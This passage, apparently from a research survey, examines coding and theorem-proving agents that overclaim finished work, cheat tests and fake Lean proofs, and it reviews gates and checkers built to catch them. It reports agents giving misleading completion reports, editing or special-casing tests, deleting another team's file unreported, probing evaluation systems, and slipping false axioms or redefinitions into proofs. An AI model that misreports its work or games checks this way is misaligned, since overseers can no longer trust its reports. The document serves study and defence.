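| Qwen3.8-27B (open model) | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| **All twelve** | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, so its row covers only 40 runs. Grok-4.6's reports seldom made a false statement about coverage but usually didn't mention the gap. A checker that tests only the statements in a report would pass most of Grok's incomplete reviews, unless the rules also required the agent to state what it had read.

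Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they at least warned their readers. These rates pool tasks of unequal difficulty. For example, admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to spot. A more direct comparison is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose relevant lines had all appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the rest.

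Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The overclaiming rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for everyday requests.

Training may be one cause, since OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came after that change, but 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

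### When subagents do the reading

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave six Claude and GPT models the same five tasks. They required the agents to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited subagents in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
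| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports by a third because more reviews were completed, but the reviews that remained incomplete hardly ever came with a warning. The share of incomplete reviews reported without a warning rose mostly in the Claude models, from 65% to 88%. The GPT models were already at 95% without subagents. The reviews left incomplete with delegation may also have been harder, since delegation presumably completed the easier ones.

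A file counted as read if any agent in the team had read it, so some of the false claims may have started with a subagent and been repeated by an orchestrator with no direct knowledge of the matter. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The experiment does not show how many false claims arose this way.

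### Unfaithful reports in real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem outside the laboratory, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. They call a claim *unfaithful* if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it, a broader category than overclaims.

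The study began with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reports, and kept the cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded the problem. Two authors then compared each claim with the records and sorted 339 into four categories. They left another 56 unresolved because the records did not establish what had happened.

| Category | Claims | Example |
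| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported all changes in place, but some of the page's controls were unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent placed a new fix in a set of changes that had merged an hour earlier |

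A few claims fall into more than one category. The 69.3% figure is a share of the unfaithful claims that users noticed and agents conceded. It may be too high for unfaithful claims in general, because a user who tries a broken feature will notice an overstated success sooner than a wrong explanation.

To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues took a separate sample of 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.2%). In the challenged cases, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

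They also built a detector, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and checks each one against the log of the work that preceded the report, using the four categories as a guide. The baseline was the same model with the same log and a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

| On 2,356 claims from 409 reports | FaithDetector | Plain request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
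| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 (average F1 for faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The gain may not come from the categories, because the plain request did not ask the model to go through the report claim by claim. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a particular file. The command normally does create it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

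### Passing tests that don't support the claim

Many of the unfaithful reports were based on real work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent was repairing a plugin that made the coding tool OpenCode hang on startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and ran a test in which it started in 19 milliseconds, then told the user that it should now start normally. The user tried it immediately, and OpenCode still hung. The test had used a mock client in place of OpenCode, so it never exercised the services the plugin had to work with.

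In another case, a user wanted changes merged into a pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting acceptance into a project. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

An independent service could have signed genuine records of both test runs. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) classes a rerun of a test suite as "hard" evidence because accepting it doesn't require trust in the model, and these runs would qualify too. But the plugin's test could not show whether the plugin started inside OpenCode. The 225 tests may have been good evidence about the code, but they didn't show where the agent had delivered it.

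Reports of finished work often run together three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What may still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A command ran without an error | An outside program's record of the run | The command tested nothing relevant |
| The code meets the tests | A run of the agreed tests on this exact version | The tests leave out something the task requires |
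| The task is done | A check of every requirement, including delivery | The requirements are incomplete, or the person or model checking them made a mistake |

Simple checks can rule out some empty test runs. *Assay* (2026) describes a gate that accepts a claim of passing tests only if the command looks like a test program for the right language and has produced output. Unless a person approves, the number of tests also must not fall below the number in earlier evidence, so an agent cannot simply delete a failing test. *Assay* presents these checks as a minimum and does not promise that the evidence is sufficient. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) disregards tests that the agent wrote itself, but acknowledges that passing the remaining tests does not show that those tests would expose the defect in question.

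A coding agent can pass its tests and still fall far short of finishing the task. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built, extended or improved other agents to a customer's written requirements. For building and extending, the coding agent could try its work on two example cases, and the evaluators then ran the result on six hidden ones. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some coding agents had fitted their work to the examples, which is a problem with the work itself and not only with how it is reported.

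Wang and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with their records. The records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. They contradicted none of the reports in which the coding agent admitted partial failure. These rates are low given that the newly built agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. If its examples have passed, a coding agent may have nothing in its record that contradicts a claim to have finished, so this comparison would not reveal failures on the hidden cases.

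Some of the agents that came out of this process also made false reports. Of 33 delivered agents with added features, 13 reported outcomes that their own logs or saved state contradicted. One of them, which maintains documentation, left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case. It still declared its work complete and passed every automatic check that its output was valid.

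### One patch, from worker to release

For coding agents, an admission gate controls the official status of the work, such as "tested", "reviewed" or "done". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, describe a strict version, in which a program called the State Gateway is the only thing that can change that status. A patch that fixes a bug would pass through it as follows:

1. A controller agent chooses the task. The Gateway creates an assignment that specifies the goal, the agent's role, a hash of the instructions and the current version of the official status.
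2. A worker agent fixes the bug and runs the tests. A separate program captures every change to the code and calculates a hash of the complete patch. It then stores the worker's report and test evidence so that nobody can alter them.
3. The Gateway admits the report only if the report, patch, assignment and current status all match. It should therefore refuse a test result from an earlier version of the patch or from another task.
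4. A reviewer agent receives its own assignment and the exact patch that the worker submitted. It can read the patch but not edit it, because a repaired patch would no longer be the one that the worker tested. The Gateway checks the reviewer's report in the same way and won't let the worker act as its own reviewer.
5. The Gateway closes the task once it has confirmation that the timer which starts new rounds of work has stopped.

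After a task is closed in LoopSkill, a person must still decide whether to release the code. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a step at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. A person approves one exact version of the code for release to a test environment, and the approval can be used only once. If anyone changes the code afterwards, the approval and the earlier test results no longer count.

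A release agent then merges the approved version and follows it through the build and deployment. It checks that the running service is that version, that the service is healthy, and that a basic use of the product works. MewDesign added these checks after a deployment service replied "accepted" before the running software had changed, which showed only that the request had arrived. Release to customers still requires a person.

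Checking the version would have prevented another false report that Yang and colleagues studied. An agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check showed an older version, and the new one had not started. Checking the version would not have helped with the plugin, because its test ran on the right code for the right task. Claims that attach evidence to the wrong source, object or version made up only 8.3% of the unfaithful claims in their catalogue. For most of the others, someone has to judge whether the evidence is relevant to the claim, and in these systems that is mainly the reviewer's job.

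A reviewer can find much that tests miss. According to the project page for Proof-or-Stop, another gate of this kind, independent review produced 93% of one set of findings while the author's own tests were passing.

### Gates tested with injected faults

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that marks work as "reviewed", "tested" or "done" only if there is fresh, machine-checkable evidence that matches the current source code. Otherwise the agent has to repair the work, report a lesser result or stop. In tests across ten scenarios, the gate never marked unfinished work as done. The researchers also tampered with its evidence receipts in 18 different ways, and the gate rejected them all.

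In their main experiment, they injected faults into the work and counted how often a loop of agents "amplified" a faulty result, meaning one that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

| Version | Faulty results amplified, of 1,800 |
| --- | --- |
| Simple loop with a comparable computing budget | 31 (1.7%) |
| Loop with a reviewer whose findings are advisory | 14 (0.8%) |
| Loop that cannot proceed until review is satisfied | 2 (0.1%) |

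The gate reduced the rate by 1.6 percentage points compared with the simple loop (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5). The comparison with the advisory reviewer is more informative because a reviewer looked for problems in both versions. It suggests that making the loop act on the reviewer's findings helped more than just making them available. Khosravi and Huo's agents likewise reported conclusions despite failed checks that they could see. According to the project page, the gate used almost the same number of tokens, the units in which providers charge for text, as the advisory version.

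Injecting faults gives researchers enough of them to compare gates, but the results depend on which faults they choose. The results do not show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work, or whether the gate would catch other kinds. The experiment also used one model family and 24 tasks, so many of the 1,800 runs repeated the same problem. These counts cover only faulty results, so a gate that blocked everything would have received the best possible score, zero.

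### Gates tested on ordinary work

Pang and colleagues report what their gate did during normal development, without injected faults. Five pull requests reached the point at which the system ties approval to an exact version. Three went on to a test release, and two stopped before merging. Once, someone added new code after approval, and the system refused to reuse the old test results. Five pull requests are too few to estimate an error rate, and there was no comparison without the gate. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the code could still change between the check and the action that relies on it.

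In a more demanding trial, Zhao and colleagues compared LoopSkill with an ordinary coding agent and with a worker and reviewer that had no gate. The agents had up to 30 minutes for each of 20 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of bug reports. Hidden tests then determined whether each patch was correct, regardless of what the agents had reported.

| Version | Correct patches |
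| --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Worker and reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

LoopSkill did not complete its process in any of the 19 runs. Eight runs stopped because the report did not match the patch in the required form, six because of problems setting up the task or identifying the agents, three because the system could not confirm that a message had arrived, and two because an agent broke the rules. Seven runs still produced a correct patch. At least five of those seven stopped for administrative reasons, since only two runs stopped over broken rules.

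The ordinary agent succeeded on six tasks that LoopSkill failed, and the reverse never happened. Zhao and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because they had planned 140 runs and cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results. The time limit also puts a system with more steps at a disadvantage, and LoopSkill might do better on work that lasts for days and is interrupted. But the small sample can't easily explain why LoopSkill finished none of its 19 runs.

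These results illustrate a trade-off between *safety* (here, never advancing work on bad evidence) and *liveness* (eventually finishing sound work). LoopSkill let no incorrect patches through to completion, but only because it let no patches through at all. Zhao and colleagues do not claim a false-accept rate. To measure one, they would have had to submit a known number of invalid reports and count how many the Gateway admitted.

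A fault in a gate can also make it look safer than it is. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports 47 defects in a catalogue of gates that had passed review and were in use. One gate accepted an operations manual that had all the required headings but no text under them. In a test with 233 deliberately damaged outputs, the gates failed to run on 84. The original calculation left these cases out, which made the rate of false accepts look perfect. The surrounding software can also turn a failure to run into an acceptance. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the code-hosting service GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped", so a gate there must report missing evidence as a failure.

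Zhao and colleagues trace most of LoopSkill's stoppages to clerical work left to language models, which had to copy long identifiers, choose between several hashes and fill in strict forms. They don't propose loosening the system's checks. A conventional program could do all of this clerical work from information the system already holds, leaving the models to write and review the code. They have not yet tested a version built that way.

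## Passing a test without doing the task

When an agent's code must pass tests to be accepted, the agent can write correct code or code that passes the tests and does little else. Researchers call taking a shortcut that the instructions forbid *reward hacking*, or cheating. The agent's report that the tests passed is then true, unlike an overclaim, but it does not support the claim that the task is done.

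Cheating is hard to count in ordinary work because someone has to read each solution and judge whether it is honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by using tests that no honest solution can pass. They changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, and told agents to follow the written task where the two conflicted. An honest agent fails every time, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

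### A test that contradicts the task

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True if a number is prime and False otherwise. Since 7 is prime, a correct function returns True for it. The benchmark changes tests in two ways:

| Version of the tests | Required answer for 7 | Result for a correct function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | True | Passes |
| One-off change | False | Fails |
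| Conflicting change | True in one test, False in another | Fails |

An agent can pass the one-off version by adding an exception for 7 to a correct function. The conflicting version is harder to pass because an ordinary function doesn't give two answers for the same input. The agent has to edit the tests, change how they compare answers, or write a function whose answer changes between calls.

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the changes to the tests. They applied both kinds to 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each of which needs a single function, and to 349 real bug repairs from SWE-bench, which can involve many files. For the repairs, they confirmed that the known correct solution failed the changed tests. Agents could read and edit the tests. They had up to ten attempts and received a report of the failures after each one.

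Passing a test without doing the task doesn't prove bad intent. Specifications go out of date, and an agent might take the test as the better guide to what the customer wants. Whatever the agent's intent, the result is a false accept for a receiver relying on the written task, because the accepted work doesn't do what the task describes.

### How often agents cheated, and how

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Tools may explain part of this gap, because agents had a full set for SWE-bench and none for LiveCodeBench, and Zhong and colleagues found that more elaborate tools generally went with more cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3, with an average of 38% across all eight models.

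More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The benchmark counts only successful cheating, so this pattern may partly reflect skill at cheating rather than willingness to cheat. Task difficulty did not seem to cause the cheating, since agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones.

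The cheating took four forms:

- editing the tests, despite an instruction not to
- recognising a test's input and returning the answer it expects
- returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with
- keeping track of earlier calls, so that the same input gets different answers

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs, so blocking one method would leave them three others.

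### What reduced cheating

| Countermeasure | Cheating | Honest work on the original tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the tests | Close to zero | Scores fell |
| Let agents read the tests but not edit them | Fell most for models that mainly edit tests | Scores recovered from the loss caused by hiding tests |
| Stricter instructions, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% to 1% | No significant change |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% | Not reported |
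| A way to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | A relatively small loss |

The result for hidden tests follows partly from the design, because an agent that has never seen the changed test is unlikely to guess the wrong answer it requires. But if a hidden test were merely weak, many wrong programs would pass it by accident. Hiding tests probably hurt honest work because visible tests often specify details that the written task leaves open.

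Zhong and colleagues' loosest instructions told agents to pass all the tests, which the agents may have taken as permission to cheat. Without those words, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strictest instructions told agents that found a flawed test to stop and explain the flaw, and not to fit the code to the test. With these instructions, GPT-5 almost never cheated on the same tasks, but o3 still cheated on 33%.

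A later experiment also found that instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and added increasingly severe warnings against cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest warning, and warnings increased cheating in four. Models also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure.

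### Why agents need a way to abstain

The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench already told agents to stop at a flawed test. But after each failed attempt, the surrounding software returned a list of failures and waited for another attempt, so agents had no recognised way to stop. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a fixed message they could send to end the run and ask for human help. This produced the fall from 54% to 9% for GPT-5.

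Any evidence requirement can create the same pressure. If a release agent accepts only "the tests passed" with a record attached, a coding agent with a faulty test can only cheat or keep failing until it runs out of time. An agent that cannot abstain has a reason to fabricate evidence. In the payoff model of forgery, when agents were rewarded for honestly reporting that a search had found nothing, forging was the better choice only against a weaker checker.

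Two newer models also tried to cheat when they could not solve a task honestly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model never left the permitted area in five runs of a hacking exercise that it could solve honestly. When the only solution lay outside that area, it left in four runs out of five. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a model given a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

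Letting agents report a faulty test may not stop them from cheating if they expect only a pass to count. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could report instead of passing. Of the GPT-5.6-luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid added one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 did, even in a team setting. The sentence describes an ordinary test-based gate, so a receiver that announces such a gate should also say that it accepts reports of faulty tests.

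An abstention is also a claim, and an agent could use it to avoid hard work. The receiver can guard against this by asking the agent to name the faulty test and the part of the task that the test contradicts. That answer is usually quicker to check than a finished solution.

### Newer models

All eight models tested in the original ImpossibleBench study have since been superseded. The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The table combines figures taken directly from the tracker with tracker figures reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

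| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures don't show that cheating has fallen since GPT-5's 76%, because the tasks differ. ImpossibleBench uses only coding tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. Gray Swan's scenarios are everyday agent tasks, and most have an honest solution. Its definition of cheating also includes harming other people, as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of software builds. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

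Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Results for the same model can change with the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 4% of Gray Swan's runs, yet in Vaid's experiments it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, found that measured cheating rates depend on how the task is framed, which tools the agent may use, how the grader behaves and what software runs the agent. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, and that the models did not reliably admit to these attempts when asked.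 Unlike Zhong and colleagues, it found no clear relationship between cheating and capability.

### When a cheat enters the shared record

When a test accepts one agent's cheat, other agents that see the accepted work can become more likely to cheat. Vaid's agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. In one experiment, 44% of GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

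Rejecting the cheat afterwards only partly helped. A reviewer model approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. The rejected code still showed them a method that worked on the test. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In a separate experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after exposure to one cheater, compared with 12 after one warning about the faulty test and 2 after two warnings. A gate could also keep rejected code out of the shared record so that other agents never see it.

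### Who should write the test

An agent that writes the tests for its own work is likely to build its misunderstandings into them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Dhuri gave coding agents small web applications to extend, along with a one-page file of rules. One rule required a safeguard against repeated requests, and another required the agent to follow the task exactly. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the first rule and added a requirement that was not in the task. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests did.

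Codex CLI resolved a conflict between two rules differently from Dhuri and wrote tests that reflected its own choice, which is not cheating. The 11 steps came from only four applications, because mistakes carried over from one step to the next, so they do not give a reliable rate. Still, the case shows that whoever writes the tests decides what counts as done. The receiver has good reason to make that decision itself, because it bears the consequences. In proof-carrying code, the consumer likewise works out what the producer must prove.

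Receivers sometimes write tests that are wrong, a situation ImpossibleBench in effect simulates, so a receiver that writes the tests needs to let the agent dispute them. It should probably also hold some tests back. A few examples help an agent understand the task, but some of the coding agents in AgentSWE fitted their work to the examples they could see.

A third party's tests can be weak even though it has less reason to favour the claimant. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. The auditors told agents running on three frontier models to look for ways to pass without solving the task, without showing them the checks' code. The agents succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). A judge model separated these shortcuts from honest solutions, and the auditors found no mistakes in the first 49 tasks they reviewed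 by hand. The result shows that hiding a weak test's code gives limited protection, but because the agents were told to look for shortcuts, it is weak evidence of how often agents take them unprompted.

Someone can read the code as well as run the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared the two approaches on LiveCodeBench problems that made cheating easy. A judge model reading the code detected clear cases very effectively, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Zhong and colleagues found that judge models caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the small LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case the judge missed, the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated option names, but the changed test required the program to prefer one of them. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility",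 and the judge accepted the explanation.

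## Formal proofs from agents that may cheat

A formal proof covers every case, whereas a test suite tries only some inputs. An agent claiming that a theorem holds can therefore give another agent much stronger evidence than a test run. Lean, the language that EG-VAR uses for claims about tables, is also the usual choice for AI work in mathematics. But models have found ways to make Lean accept proofs that establish nothing, and even a valid proof may prove the wrong statement.

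### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem consists of a *statement* and a *proof*. This one is complete:

```
theorem sum_right : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  rfl
```

The first line contains the theorem's name and statement, and the second is the proof. The command `rfl`, short for reflexivity, makes Lean work out both sides and check that they are equal.

Lean expands commands like this, called *tactics*, into a full derivation, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in programming, and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type. Bugs in a tactic do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

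The next theorem is false, but it also compiles:

```
theorem sum_wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts a file containing it, with a warning, so that people can outline a long argument and fill in the gaps later. As Xin, Schneidman and colleagues point out in *AXLE* (2026), a file can also compile with an invented axiom or a reworded theorem, so a file that compiles may not prove the original theorem.

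An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one allows a proof to use an element chosen from any nonempty collection, and one lets related objects count as the same thing, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. Anyone can add more, including the theorem they were supposed to prove, and `sorry` works by adding one. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. On Lean's discussion forum, Rute (2025) suggested that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

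An axiom that contradicts the others is worse, because an agent can use it to prove `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction. If the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, the agent can use that proof to prove any statement.

### Comparator

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) needed a checker that a cheating agent could not fool. They gave AI agents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026, so there was no answer key. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the conjectures, and the other four models tested settled none.

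They accepted a proof only if it passed Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator takes a trusted copy of the statement and the agent's untrusted submission, and applies several rules. Each rule stops a different kind of cheating:

| Rule | Cheating that it stops |
| --- | --- |
| Only the text of the proof leaves the agent's computing environment | Altering the agent's own copy of Lean, its library or the statement |
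| The proof compiles in a sandbox, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside it | Hiding code in the proof that runs during compilation and changes the verdict |
| The theorem's statement matches the trusted copy exactly | Proving an easier theorem that looks similar |
| Every definition behind the statement matches too | Redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivially true |
| The proof uses only the three standard axioms | Assuming the result, or leaving a `sorry` |
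| The kernel checks the whole submission again from the beginning | Turning off the kernel's check, or inserting results that the kernel never saw |

As in proof-carrying code, the agent can't choose what it has to prove.

The axiom rule also excludes a shortcut in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the proof then depends on the whole compiler. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates the danger. The security company found a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled version didn't match its logical definition. When asked for one character at a extremely distant position, the function correctly returned nothing under its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Lean could therefore prove that the same extract was both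 empty and not empty, and Trail of Bits used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean marked the proof as checked, and the kernel had worked correctly. But the list of axioms contained a fourth entry for the compiler, so Comparator's axiom rule should have rejected the proof.

An older checker, SafeVerify, applies much the same rules. Adamczewski (2026) used it in *OEIS Open* to test models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences. With either checker, the receiver still has to trust the kernel, the checker itself and the isolation between the agent's environment and the checker's. Adamczewski and Bloom call an accepted proof definitive, which is true as long as none of these fails and the trusted statement is the right one.

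### Cheating by models trained to prove theorems

Developers train theorem-proving models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, so a model can learn to exploit any gap in the check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an early case. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches for useful results could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and the usual warning about `sorry` did not appear. At least three published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and two in PutnamBench, which uses Putnam competition problems.

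Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that models trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim. The researchers also list the bug among the problems Comparator does not solve. This is surprising, because a theorem that never reached the kernel should be missing when Comparator repeats the kernel's check.

There is much stronger evidence from the Chinese company Meituan. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, report that the share of accepted proofs shot up around the 80th step of training. Their software had confirmed that each file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. They found nine patterns of cheating, which fall into three groups:

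- **Changing the problem.** The model replaced the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, redefined a concept in it, altered a quantity it depended on, or changed the meaning of a basic relation such as "divides".
- **Adding assumptions.** The model declared a false axiom, or introduced a contradictory premise before the theorem so that it applied to everything below.
- **Avoiding the check.** The model told the compiler to stop before it reached the theorem, changed Lean's syntax, or marked its code as exempt from safety checks.

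The LongCat team illustrates the patterns with a Putnam problem from 2025. Suppose a set of positive whole numbers contains, for every n in it, all the positive divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The problem is to decide whether the set must contain every positive whole number. If a definition elsewhere in the file supplies the 2025, a model can change it to 15 without changing how the theorem looks. The difference is then zero, which every positive whole number divides, so the answer follows immediately.

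The team then wrote a program to screen the structure of each file for these patterns, and resumed training from step 80 with the screen in place. They compared the two models on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | Trained without the screen | Trained with the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
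| Also passes the screen | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Of the 999 proofs by the first model that the old check accepted, 713 (about 71%) were fake. The retrained model produced many more valid proofs, so learning to cheat had displaced learning to prove in the first model. But the screen also rejected 203 of the 702 proofs by the retrained model that passed the old check. Some of these rejections may be due to cheating that the model had already begun before step 80. The screen may also reject some honest proofs that use a suspicious construction.

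Wang, Zhang and colleagues built their screen from patterns they had seen, so it may miss new ones. Comparator compares what the kernel finally receives with the trusted statement, so it doesn't need to recognise a trick. Each of the nine patterns should break at least one of Comparator's rules.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. In July 2026 it was a famous open problem.

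On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), the bug did not affect Comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, also accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) state that an attacker could exploit this bug even against Comparator.

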